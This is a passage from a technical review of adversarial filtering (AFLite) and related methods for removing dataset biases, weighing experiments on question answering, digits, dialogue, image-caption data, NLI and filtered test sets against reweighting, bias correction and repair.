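### Why accuracy fell on question answering

AFLite predicts labels from a fixed list, but an answer can be any run of words in a passage. Gokhale and colleagues therefore replaced its loop with a different procedure:

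1. Divide the training set at random into ten parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other nine.
3. Have that model predict the answers in the held-out part from the passage alone, without the question.
4. Score each prediction by F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer that runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words).
5. Keep the 10% of examples with the lowest F1.

This procedure uses a partial-input test as a filter. If a passage contains a single date, for example, a model might guess that the date is the answer, and the filter would delete the question. Unlike AFLite, it makes one prediction per example and never rescores the data after deleting some of it.

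The researchers report withholding the question when the models made their predictions, but do not mention withholding it in training. If the models were trained with questions, input without them would be unfamiliar, and some answers would reflect that instead of a cue. Elazar and colleagues warned about this problem.

The 90% removal rate is a more serious problem. A model that guesses without seeing the question will often pick an answer that shares no words with the correct one. Many more than a tenth of the examples may therefore have an F1 of zero, which would leave them tied in the ranking. To remove 90%, the filter would then have to delete many questions that the passage-only models had failed to answer.

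It is unclear how much of the 11.5-point loss comes from the choice of examples, because the study has no random tenth of Natural Questions for comparison. In the earlier notation, F − A is −11.5, but F − R and R − A are unknown. The filtered tenth could even be better than a random tenth and still give lower accuracy than the full dataset.

### Why accuracy fell on digits

For digits, Gokhale and colleagues controlled for dataset size by training models on random and filtered subsets of equal size, from 10% of the data upwards. The models trained on random subsets had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and both kinds of model improved with more data. The amount of data removed therefore explains part of the drop in accuracy, but the examples the filter kept were also worse for training than randomly chosen ones.

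The type of test may explain why. MNIST's digits are black and white, so colour and background cannot predict the label, and the filter has no such association to remove. MNIST also has no coloured digits that the filter could keep to help with the new tests. Filtering can help when a dataset contains a misleading cue and examples that contradict it, but MNIST's problem is a lack of variety. The debiasing method for digits passes each image through a random layer that changes features such as colour and texture. This adds the missing variety, which probably explains the method's 23-point gain.

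A network trained on MNIST recognises 98.4% of new MNIST digits, so most images that AFLite deletes are probably clear examples rather than biased ones. The tenth that it keeps would contain many badly written or ambiguous digits, which would prepare a network poorly for reading house numbers.

### A toy example with a cue

The study also includes an artificial dataset of 10,000 points in two classes, one on an inner circle and one on an outer circle. A fifth of the points form two clusters that add a cue to the class, with inner points on the right and outer points on the left. The filter deleted 9,000 points. It removed both clusters, but they held only 2,000 points, so at least 7,000 of the deleted points came from outside them. A linear classifier trained on the remaining points did worse on out-of-distribution points than one trained on all the data.

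This result shows little about filtering in general. If the linear classifier had only the two coordinates, it could not learn the core feature from any subset, just as in the circles experiment by Le Bras and colleagues. A classifier with a curved boundary would have better tested how much of the real pattern remained after filtering.

The deletions were also uneven, emptying some sectors of the circles. The remaining points may therefore contain a reversed cue, with inner points more common on the left, which would be the side effect Gururangan and colleagues predicted.

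### Small adversarial changes to the input

Gokhale and colleagues also tested whether filtering protects a model from adversarial examples, the deliberately altered inputs described earlier. For an input x with label y, a model f and a limit ε on the size of the change, the most damaging change is

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖ < ε of loss(f(x + δ), y).

Adversarial robustness is the share of examples that the model still gets right after this change. Words cannot change by such small amounts, so the researchers used two other tests for text. They applied six standard alterations, such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms, and counted how many attempts an attacking program needed to fool the model.

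Filtering lowered accuracy on the altered text from 79.7% to 64.3% for NLI and from 59.5% to 47.4% for question answering. The researchers conclude that filtering significantly harms robustness. However, the filtered models were also less accurate on unaltered text. On question answering, the alterations lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy by 4.2 points and the filtered model's by only 2.2.

The NLI results follow a similar pattern. On each of the six alterations, the filtered model's score was between 79% and 82% of the unfiltered model's. Such a uniform loss suggests that the filtered model is weaker overall rather than especially sensitive to the alterations. The number of attempts needed to fool the models also changed little, from 53.6 to 51.1 for NLI and from 19.6 to 19.2 for question answering.

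The evidence that filtering does real harm is stronger on digits. The researchers tested ten attacks at 20 strengths, and the filtered network did worse against all ten, although its accuracy on ordinary digits was only 3.1 points lower. But it had trained on a tenth of the images. Across training sets of different sizes, robustness and out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise together, which may only mean that both benefit from more data.

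### Filtering in a dialogue system

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, used a version of AFLite on systems that help people book hotels or find restaurants. A partial-input test showed a strong bias in the dialogue dataset MultiWOZ. When the researchers reduced the dialogues to frequent phrases such as "I need to" and retrained an existing system on them, its score for naming the right hotel, restaurant or other entity fell only from 35.8 to 34.3. Ten entities also accounted for about 64% of all entity mentions.

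The researchers split the task into two steps so that they could filter it. One network writes a reply with a placeholder such as "[restaurant_name]", and BERT then chooses the entity that fills it. The second step is a classification problem, which suits AFLite. Each round trained 100 linear classifiers on random 30% samples and deleted every example that reached the usual threshold of 0.75.

They also tried contrastive pretraining, which teaches BERT to give similar embeddings to a full sentence and to the same sentence without its frequent phrases. The table shows the entity score (F1, out of 100) with and without each method. For the second row, a program replaced words in the users' messages with paraphrases. SMD and SGD are dialogue datasets from other sources.

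| Test | Neither method | Filtering | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 36.7 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| MultiWOZ, paraphrased words | 11.3 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| Hotels, after training on other topics | 5.8 | 15.3 | 18.0 | 23.9 |
| SMD | 13.6 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| SGD | 6.1 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 11.4 |

Filtering lowered the in-distribution score by 5 points and raised every other score in the table. The gains of 6.9 points on SMD and 3.7 on SGD are much larger than the standard deviation over five runs, which was below 1 point. This is some of the best evidence for filtering outside NLI, because SMD and SGD were built independently of MultiWOZ. But the scores are still low, and contrastive pretraining alone did slightly better than filtering alone.

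Filtering more than doubled the score on paraphrased words, which also limits the conclusion about robustness. Like the six standard alterations in the earlier study, the paraphrasing program does not search for the most damaging change. Filtering can therefore make a model much less sensitive to wording, at least when the original model depends heavily on a few phrases.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of choosing examples, because Yang and colleagues did not train on a random subset of the same size. They also used the filtered examples in an extra training step, in which they froze BERT and trained a new output layer. Part of the gain could come from that step.

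A more even balance of labels could also explain the gain. In the first three rounds, the filter removed almost 5,000 examples of the most common entity, and the researchers attribute the gain to the flatter distribution. If they are right, deleting random examples of common entities might work as well, without an adversary. Training on a random subset with the same number of examples of each entity would test this.

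### Filtering as a baseline for ordering events

The results are less favourable in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how models work out the order of events in a text. People usually see a doctor after they get sick, but a text can describe the opposite, and a model that relies on the usual order gets it wrong. The researchers compared their own method with several baselines, including AFLite, which they ran with 20 linear classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. The embeddings came from pretrained networks not fine-tuned on the task.

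The tests used two datasets, TORQUE and MATRES, and "conflict" subsets of each. The conflict subsets contain examples whose right answer goes against a pattern in the training data, such as the tendency to mention events in the order they happened. The table gives F1 scores. Micro-F1 counts every example equally, while macro-F1 gives each label the same weight, however rare it is.

| | Without filtering | With AFLite |
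|---|---|---|
| TORQUE, all examples | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| TORQUE, conflict subsets | 73.6 | 72.3 |
| MATRES, all examples (micro) | 70.8 | 64.3 |
| MATRES, conflict subsets (micro) | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| MATRES, all examples (macro) | 44.9 | 43.4 |
| MATRES, conflict subsets (macro) | 31.8 | 32.7 |

Filtering made almost no difference on TORQUE as a whole and lowered most of the scores on MATRES. Removing a cue should help most on the conflict subsets, but the only improvement there was 0.9 points of macro-F1. Some subsets are very small (one has 42 examples), so differences of about a point mean little. The researchers' proposed method, which adds generated texts with unusual orders of events, improved all six scores.

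The filter's effect on the balance of labels could explain why micro- and macro-F1 moved in opposite directions on the MATRES conflict subsets. "Before" is the correct label for 52% of MATRES examples. If the filter deleted many of those, the final model would predict the rarer labels more often, which would raise macro-F1 but lower micro-F1.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than the losses suggest. The conflict subsets come from the same datasets as the training examples, so they are not out-of-distribution tests. The description of the settings also omits how many examples were deleted. The filter may have removed very few from TORQUE, in which case the unchanged score there is little evidence about the method.

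### Text inside pictures

Other filters target a cue that researchers already know about. Models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions, using many millions of pairs collected from the web. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined 500 pairs from one such collection, LAION. In 21% of them, the only link between picture and caption was text inside the picture, as on many book covers. In another 19%, both the text and the visual content matched the caption, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". A model can match all these pairs using only the text in the picture, which is a shallow cue if the goal is to recognise objects.

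Their filter, T-MARS, has three steps:

1. Find the areas of each picture that contain text.
2. Paint over them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. Use an existing CLIP model to measure how well the painted picture still matches its caption, and remove the half of the dataset with the lowest match.

The final model trains on the original pictures, not the ones with their text painted over. T-MARS hides the text and measures how well the rest of the picture matches the caption, rather than using an adversary to find easy examples. It can therefore keep the picture of the wine bottle, which AFLite might delete as too predictable.

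The table shows the percent accuracy of an image network on ImageNet and on six related tests with unusual pictures, including ImageNet-A. The network was trained on either 64 million LAION pairs or a selection from them. It never trained on ImageNet, so all seven tests are out-of-distribution.

| Pairs kept | Share kept | ImageNet | Six related tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26.3 | 23.2 |
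| Best match with the caption, text visible | 50% | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| No text that overlaps with the caption | 86% | 29.1 | 24.9 |
| Best match with the caption, text painted over (T-MARS) | 50% | 32.5 | 27.5 |

Here filtering beats the full dataset by 6.1 points on ImageNet and 4.3 on the related tests. The comparison is also fairer than most because every model trained on 64 million pairs in total. Models with half the data went through each pair twice. The second row is a control of equal size, selected with the same kind of score but without hiding the text. It did slightly worse than the full dataset, so the gain comes from hiding the text rather than from keeping fewer or better-matched pairs.

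The filter is imprecise. In the sample of 500, it removed 95 of the 103 pairs linked only by text, but also 76 of the 234 with matching visual content and no text. It kept 46 of the 96 pairs linked by both text and visual content, while the method that removes every picture with overlapping text kept 21.

A separate experiment by Maini and colleagues supports keeping such pairs. They added different kinds of picture to a base set of 180,000. Pictures with both matching text and matching content helped about as much as those with matching content alone, while pictures with only matching text did as much harm as mislabelled ones. So an example that contains a cue can be worth keeping if its core feature is clear, which agrees with Fazla and Hashemi's results.

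T-MARS had favourable conditions because its researchers knew the cue, could find it automatically and had millions of pairs to spare. Most of SNLI's cues are harder to hide, because removing "not" from a sentence changes its meaning.

### Removing questions that need no picture

Developers of multimodal models now apply similar filters to their training questions. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 263,071 questions about videos and images, with the answer options but without the videos or images. They deleted the questions it answered correctly, which left 181,710. One type of deleted question can be answered from general knowledge, such as what a person descending a cliff uses for support (a rope).

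They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can already answer questions about videos, on the remaining questions. The table gives its average accuracy on three independent video benchmarks, depending on how many frames of each video it saw:

| Additional training | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| All questions | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| Filtered questions | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

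The model scored 4.6 to 6.2 points higher when trained on the filtered set of questions than on the full set. But training on the full set made the model worse than no additional training, so filtering improved on the starting model by only 2.2 to 2.4 points. Two thirds of the 6.2-point difference at 64 frames comes from one benchmark, MMVU, where the model scored 65.6% with the filtered set and 53.2% with the full set.

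The full-data model may also differ from the filtered one in more than its training questions. Its scores are identical to those of an earlier model, Video-R1. Zhang and colleagues write that Video-R1's training included a supervised warm-up before the stage that used these questions. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training also did badly on MMVU, at 55.4%. Some of the apparent benefit of filtering could therefore come from leaving out the warm-up.

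The main comparison does not include a random subset of 181,710 questions. Random guessing gives the right answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time. The filter deleted 31% of the questions, so if most questions had four options, lucky guesses could account for a large part of the deletions. The researchers also report gains of 3.5 to 5.0 points on benchmark questions that need the video, but they used GPT-5-mini to identify those questions too, so the test favours a model trained on questions selected in the same way.

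*VisNec* (2026) uses a finer score, which measures how much the picture helps a model with each training example. A question about whether a cow's horn is large or small scores close to zero, because general knowledge is nearly enough to answer it. A negative score means the model does better without the picture, often because the answer does not match what the picture shows. The method discards examples with negative scores and prefers high-scoring ones within each group of similar examples. This should remove some of the labelling errors that AFLite tends to keep, and the grouping should preserve variety.

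Work from 2025 and 2026 still doesn't seem to include a controlled out-of-distribution test of this kind of filtering. Such a test would involve training the same model in the same way on all the questions, on the filtered set, and on a random subset the same size as the filtered set, then comparing the three trained models on independent questions that no similar filter had selected.

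## Keeping the flagged examples: reweighting, correction and repair

AFLite gives every example a weight of one or zero, so it removes an example just above the cut-off as well as one at the top of the ranking. Gokhale and colleagues found that debiasing methods that kept all the data did much better than filtering on question answering and handwritten digits. Researchers have also used an adversary's predictions without discarding data, to reweight examples, correct for the cue during training, and choose examples to rewrite.

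### Learning a weight for each example

Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, start as AFLite does, with embeddings from a fixed network and a linear classifier that predicts labels from them. They measure bias as

B = 1 − R/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the input, and R is the classifier's average loss, or the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is log 2, or 0.69. A classifier with an average loss of 0.14 then gives a bias of 0.80.

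Each example i has a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and both R and H(Y) become weighted averages. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Change the classifier to lower its weighted loss, so that B measures the bias of the current weights accurately.
2. Change the weights to lower B, which shifts weight towards the examples that the classifier gets wrong.

Dividing by H(Y) makes the measure comparable between datasets with different numbers of labels. Unlike AFLite's classifiers, which score only held-out examples, this classifier trains on the same examples it helps to weight.

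Li and Vasconcelos applied the method to videos of human actions, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action (a pool table means billiards). They ranked the videos by weight and kept only the top of the ranking, so their experiments test selection, not weighted training. They trained a network on twelve actions from the Kinetics dataset and tested it on the same actions in HMDB51, a dataset drawn from films and other sources. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the right videos first, was 61.5% with all the training videos and between 63.1% and 63.5% with the top 75%, 50% or 25%.

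Discarding three quarters of the videos without losing accuracy is a much better result than AFLite had on ImageNet. However, the paper describes the network as pretrained on Kinetics, so the network may already have trained on the discarded videos. The comparison also has no random subset. In a different test that did include one, the researchers measured how much the network's features changed when a clip ran backwards. The score was 3.67 with all of Kinetics, 3.83 with the selected quarter and 3.59 with a random quarter, so the selected videos made the network slightly more sensitive to the order of events.

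### Training twice

A simpler method, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, needs no separate weight for every example:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Put λ copies of each listed example in a new training set, and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final model on the new set.

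The first model's training has to stop early because a large network eventually gets every training example right, which would leave the list empty. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the hair-colour task, a network classifies celebrities as blond or not blond, and the shallow cue is gender. The method in the last row uses labels that record the cue in every training example.

| | Waterbirds | Hair colour | MultiNLI | Toxic comments |
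|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Cue labels for all training data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

The gain is smallest on MultiNLI, where average accuracy also fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. This is partly because the list of errors contains few examples from the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word. These make up 1.0% of the training pairs and only 2.2% of the list, so most of the extra weight goes to other pairs. On Waterbirds, by comparison, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 19% of the list.

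The specific examples on the list seem to matter little. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed bird image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Frequent updates to the list did more damage. Accuracy was 77.1% when they recomputed errors from the final model every 10 passes, compared with 88.6% when they did so every 50. AFLite benefits from rescoring, but its classifiers stay simple throughout. Here the final model supplies the new errors, and as it relies less on the background, its errors less reliably identify the images that lack a helpful cue.

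The method needs cue labels for a validation set but not for the training data, so someone still has to know what the cue is. The researchers used these labels to choose λ and the stopping point. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, ten points below ordinary training with well-chosen settings. A validation set of 119 labelled images was enough to avoid this, but half as many was not.

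Upweighting also multiplies labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples have the wrong label, and all 20 are among the 100 that the first model misclassifies. With λ = 20, the new training set has 2,900 entries, and 400 of them, or 14%, are mislabelled. A filter that kept 200 examples, including all 20 errors, would leave 10% of them mislabelled.

### Correcting for a biased model

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and alters the loss. Researchers first train a biased model that can use only the cue, and freeze it. They then train the main model with a loss computed from the sum of the two models' log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For testing, they use only the main model.

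With two classes, let b be the probability that the biased model gives to the right label, and m the probability from the main model. The combined probability is

p = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − m)).

The gradient on the main model's output for the right label has size 1 − p, so an example changes the main model very little once p is close to 1. Suppose "not" occurs in 100 sentences, 95 of them contradictions, and the biased model has learned this rate. The table compares the gradients at the start of training, when m is 0.5, and later, when m is 0.9.

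| | b | m | p | Gradient with correction | Gradient in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees, start | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Cue conflicts, start | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Cue agrees, later | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Cue conflicts, later | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

In ordinary training, each of the 95 contradictions pushes the model towards linking "not" with contradiction by 0.5, for a total of 47.5, and the other five sentences push the opposite way by a total of 2.5. With the correction, each contradiction pushes by only 0.05 and each of the other five by 0.95, so both totals are 4.75 and they cancel. Learning the cue therefore no longer helps the main model, but the sentences still contribute to everything else it learns.

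The cancellation depends on the biased model being accurate. If the biased model memorised some of its training data and gave 0.99 instead of 0.95, the totals would be 0.95 and 4.95, and the main model would learn that "not" is evidence against contradiction. Deletion can reverse a cue in the same way. If b reached exactly 1, the gradient would be zero, as if the example had been deleted.

Two papers from 2019 developed this idea for cues that researchers can name in advance. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang give the biased model only features known to carry the bias, then train the main model to fit the error that remains. They apply this to three NLI models on SNLI and MultiNLI. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, compares several ways of combining the two models and includes tasks outside NLI,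 such as answering questions about images.

Both papers deal with cues, such as "not", that a model cannot ignore because the task also depends on them. Clark and colleagues point out that the dataset stays usable when opinions about its biases change. A researcher who discovers a new cue can train a new biased model, whereas with a filtered dataset they would have to return to the original and filter it again.

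When the cue is unknown, a deliberately limited network can replace the biased model. Fazla and Hashemi build their two-part score from such a pair of networks, but they use the score to select data and then train the final model in the ordinary way.

### Why deletion can beat extra weight

Giving rare examples more weight can produce the same nominal balance as deleting common ones. But Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that the two methods have opposite effects in networks large enough to fit every training example.

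On the hair-colour task, they weighted each combination of hair colour and gender equally and varied the size of the network. The smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, and the largest ones scored below 40%. They then deleted random examples from the larger groups until all four were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as the small network trained on all the data (88.7%).

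Their explanation is that a large network can reach zero training error in more than one way. It can use the cue and memorise the examples where the cue is wrong, or use the core feature and memorise the examples where that feature is unclear. Training favours the solution that requires less memorising. In their simplified linear model, the squared size of the weights measures this cost, and

cost of using the cue ≤ a + b × n_min,

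cost of using the core feature ≥ c × n,

where n is the number of examples, n_min is the number in which the cue conflicts with the label, and a, b and c are constants.

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 examples, the cue is wrong in 300, and the core feature is too noisy to classify a fifth of the full dataset. Using the cue means memorising 300 examples, and using the core feature means memorising 600, so the network uses the cue. If random deletion leaves 300 examples where the cue is right and 300 where it is wrong, using the cue still means memorising 300, but using the core feature means memorising only 120.

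Extra weight does not change these counts, because a network that already fits an example perfectly has almost no loss left for the weight to multiply. In the linear model, training with and without weights converges to the same boundary between the classes. The proof assumes at least 2,000 ordinary examples for each conflicting one, but the experiments show the same pattern at much lower ratios.

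The argument does not apply when training stops before the network fits every example. Liu and colleagues gave flagged examples extra weight when training large networks and still made large gains. They report that the settings chosen for worst-group accuracy usually involve fewer passes over the data and a stronger penalty on large parameter values. A language model fine-tuned for three passes, as in the SNLI experiments, may not memorise enough for the difference to matter.

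In a 2026 comparison by Fazla and Hashemi, no method is consistently best. The comparison covers training on all the images with the groups balanced and training on a random 10% chosen to balance the groups, both of which use cue labels for the training data. The table also includes logit correction, a method of the kind described above, which uses cue labels only for validation. The logit correction figures for the first two datasets come from earlier work. All figures are worst-group accuracy in percent.

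| | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, groups not balanced | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| All data, logit correction | 90.5 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| All data, groups balanced | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

Of the two balanced methods, the small subset does better on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and training on all the data does better on the other two. Logit correction scores slightly higher than either on MetaShift. The coloured digits are harder to balance because colour conflicts with the class in only 0.5% of the images. Even if a 10% subset included all of these, colour would still be helpful in 95% of its images. A much smaller subset could be balanced, but it might be too small for a model to learn the shapes of the digits. The result for the 10% subset also varied widely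 between runs.

### Repairing the flagged pairs

Reweighting cannot add sentences that a dataset lacks. Sachdeva (2021), in *We Need to Talk About Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, proposes rewriting the pairs that AFLite would delete. Part of the motive is cost, as Sachdeva estimates that 100,000 crowd-written examples cost about $70,000, and a filter discards most of those examples.

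The flagged pairs were also useful for training. A BERT model trained on 18,000 of them scored 83.8% on the SNLI evaluation pairs that AFLite keeps, while one trained on 90,000 retained pairs scored 68.1%. The first model probably learned a good deal about the task itself from the flagged pairs, because cues should be weakest in the evaluation pairs that survive the filter. Sachdeva, however, treats its higher score as inflated by cues.

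To repair a pair, an attack program finds the words that most affect a trained model's answer. It hides them, uses BERT to generate replacements, and looks for a version that changes the model's answer but keeps the sentence similar in meaning. The table compares models trained on the repaired dataset with other models. Perturbed text means test pairs with the six standard alterations that Gokhale and colleagues used. The attack score is the average number of attempts before an attack first succeeds.

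| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on perturbed text | Attack score | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by AFLite | 92,000 | 64.2 | 9.1 | 42.4 |
| Repaired SNLI | 92,000 | 74.3 | 23.0 | 45.1 |
| Random subset | 92,000 | 75.2 | 12.7 | not reported |
| Random subset with simple edits | 92,000 | 79.9 | 14.0 | not reported |
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 79.7 | 12.6 | not reported |

Repair recovered the ten points that filtering had lost on perturbed text, but so did choosing pairs at random. Random pairs with simple edits, such as swapping or deleting words, did even better. The repaired set was far ahead only on the attack score, which was measured with the same kind of attack that had produced the repaired pairs.

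The gain of 2.7 points on new data is an average over 13 test categories from HANS, the NLI Diagnostics, the Stress tests and Adversarial NLI. Nearly half of it comes from one category, the competence tests, where accuracy rose from 30.9% to 46.7%. On Adversarial NLI, accuracy fell in all three rounds, from 30–35% to 29–31%, all close to or below guessing. Without a random subset for comparison on the new data, it is also unclear whether the repaired pairs are better than ordinary ones.

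Automatic repair can also make labels wrong. In one of the thesis's examples of the attack, the first sentence describes two men working on a roof, and the second is "Two men are working outside." The program changed the men in the first sentence to boys. The sentences remain similar, but the first no longer clearly entails the second. A similarity score can't detect this, so people need to check the repaired pairs, which uses up some of the money that repair is meant to save.

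### The opposite proposal: amplifying the bias

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) object to filtering for a different reason. Schwartz and Stanovsky had argued that no filter removes every cue. Reif and Schwartz add that the remaining cues are harder to find, so a model trained on filtered data may still depend on them without anyone noticing. They propose training only on examples that don't contradict the bias and testing on examples that do, so that only a model that can learn the task despite the bias will do well.

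The researchers tried three ways of finding the contradicting examples: low confidence on a data map, low confidence for a partial-input model, and a new clustering method, which groups examples with similar embeddings and picks out those whose label differs from the most common one in their group. The table shows results for the clustering method with RoBERTa-large, in percent. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The biased training sets contain about four fifths of the original examples. For models trained on these sets, scores on the ordinary tests are averages over all three ways of splitting the data.

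| Training examples | MultiNLI, ordinary test | MultiNLI, contradicting examples | QQP, ordinary test | QQP, contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 73.5 |
| Random subset of equal size | 90.3 | 71.9 | 91.6 | 71.8 |
| Biased only | 88.4 | 50.5 | 88.3 | 31.3 |

Removing a random fifth of MultiNLI made no difference, while removing the contradicting fifth lowered accuracy by 21 points on such examples and by only 2 points on the ordinary test. On HANS, an independent dataset, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 2.9% on the half where word overlap is misleading. Label errors cannot explain the fall on HANS, whose labels follow from its templates. Some of the contradicting MultiNLI examples may still be mislabeled, since a wrong label would also make an example stand out from its group.

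Existing remedies barely helped on the biased sets. On MultiNLI examples that contradict the bias, a method that gives less weight to biased examples raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training on the most ambiguous third raised it to 51.4%. On QQP, the gains were 1.8 and 1.2 points, respectively. Reweighting and filtering both need some contradicting examples. Putting back a fifth of those removed closed about half the gap, and further additions brought smaller gains.

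Reif and Schwartz recommend the biased splits for evaluating models rather than training them, as an addition to a benchmark's usual splits, and they advise against deliberately collecting biased data. Their results support keeping a high share of examples that contradict the bias in a training set, which is what filtering tries to achieve. The objection to filtering holds for researchers who want to compare training methods, because a filtered training set makes it hard to tell whether a method overcomes bias or the data merely contained little of it, but someone who needs an accurate model has no reason to make the training data more biased.

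### When to delete, reweight or repair

The first step is to check whether the cue does harm. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied chest X-rays from four hospitals. A network can recognise the hospital from a tiny patch of an image, so if one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another, the hospital becomes a cue for pneumonia. In 108 comparisons, the researchers added a second hospital's images to the training set. They then divided patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest.

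Adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 cases and raised it in 61. The researchers then deleted images, mostly of patients without the disease, until both hospitals had the same disease rate. Deletion improved accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where the extra images had lowered it, though in 12 of those 45, training on one hospital alone was still better. Deletion also lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where the extra images had helped, probably because of the lost data. Within each disease, deletion helped most when the hospitals' disease rates were far apart.

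Deletion is therefore a good choice when the cue is strong, the data are plentiful, and the final network is large and will train until it fits every training example. It also produces a dataset that others can use without changing how they train.

Reweighting and correction suit small datasets, or those in which so few examples contradict the cue that a balanced subset would be tiny. Both require clean labels, a network trained with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, and a small validation set labeled for the cue. Correction is better when researchers can name the cue and build an accurate biased model from it, because it removes the incentive to learn the cue without discarding the other information in the examples.

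If hardly any examples contradict the cue, reweighting and deletion can't add more, so the remaining options are to repair existing examples or write new ones. Repair takes less work when a small edit, such as changing a number or swapping a picture's background, has a predictable effect on the label. When the effect is hard to predict, as with most sentence pairs, people have to check each edited example, so writing new ones may take little more work.

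## Filtering test sets

Researchers who filter only the training data can measure the effect on an unchanged test set. If they also filter the test set, a lower score may mean that the model relied on shallow cues, or just that the remaining examples are harder.

### Why accuracy falls by construction

Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, and both get the same 400 easy questions right. Deleting those 400 leaves the first model with 500 right answers out of 600, or 83%, and the second with 400 out of 600, or 67%. Neither model has changed, and the scores fall by the same amount whether the 400 questions contained cues or were simply clear. In general, if a model gets every question in a share e of the test right, deleting that share changes its accuracy from a to

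(a − e)/(1 − e),

which is lower than a unless the model was perfect.

AFLite can lower a model's score substantially even when the test set contains no spurious cues, because it keeps the examples that its adversary gets wrong, and similar networks tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the adversary and the tested model both score 90% on 1,000 questions, and the filter keeps only the 100 that the adversary gets wrong. If the tested model also gets 60 of those wrong, its score drops to 40%. Showing that cues caused part of a drop therefore requires other evidence, such as a partial-input test before and after filtering.

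### Filtered ImageNet, MultiNLI and QNLI

For their harder benchmarks, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training and test data together. On ImageNet, the accuracy of their best network, EfficientNet-B7, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. The middle column of the table shows what happens when the training set shrinks at random and the test stays the same:

| Network | All images | Random 40% for training | Filtered training and test images |
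|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4 | 65.9 | 46.9 |

Having less training data accounts for about 5.6 of the 20.9 points that EfficientNet-B7 lost. It also explains why ResNet-34 beats EfficientNet-B0 on the full dataset but loses to it after filtering, since ResNet-34 also loses after random removal.

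The remaining 15.3 points come from which images the filter kept. The butterfly images it kept include a cocoon, and the chickadees are in unusual poses, while the deleted images look much more alike. Le Bras and colleagues count the dominance of standard poses as a bias of ImageNet. But a network that recognises a chickadee in a standard pose may be using the bird itself, which is the core feature. The drop shows that these networks do worse on unusual pictures, but not how much they depend on backgrounds or other cues.

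For the two language datasets, the paper's text and its table disagree. According to the text, RoBERTa falls to 66.2% on MultiNLI and 77.7% on QNLI, but the table attaches those scores to the opposite datasets. The text is almost certainly right. In the rows that the table labels QNLI, models with partial input score 43% and 44% after filtering, which is below the 50% expected from guessing on a task with two labels but plausible for MultiNLI, which has three. The unfiltered score in those rows, 90.3%, is also close to the 89.6% that Phang and colleagues got with RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI. With the labels corrected, RoBERTa's results are:

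| Dataset and input | Before filtering | After filtering | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, both sentences | 90.3 | 66.2 | 24.1 |
| MultiNLI, second sentence only | 60.3 | 44.4 | 15.9 |
| QNLI, question and sentence | 93.7 | 77.7 | 16.0 |
| QNLI, sentence only | 63.9 | 59.4 | 4.5 |

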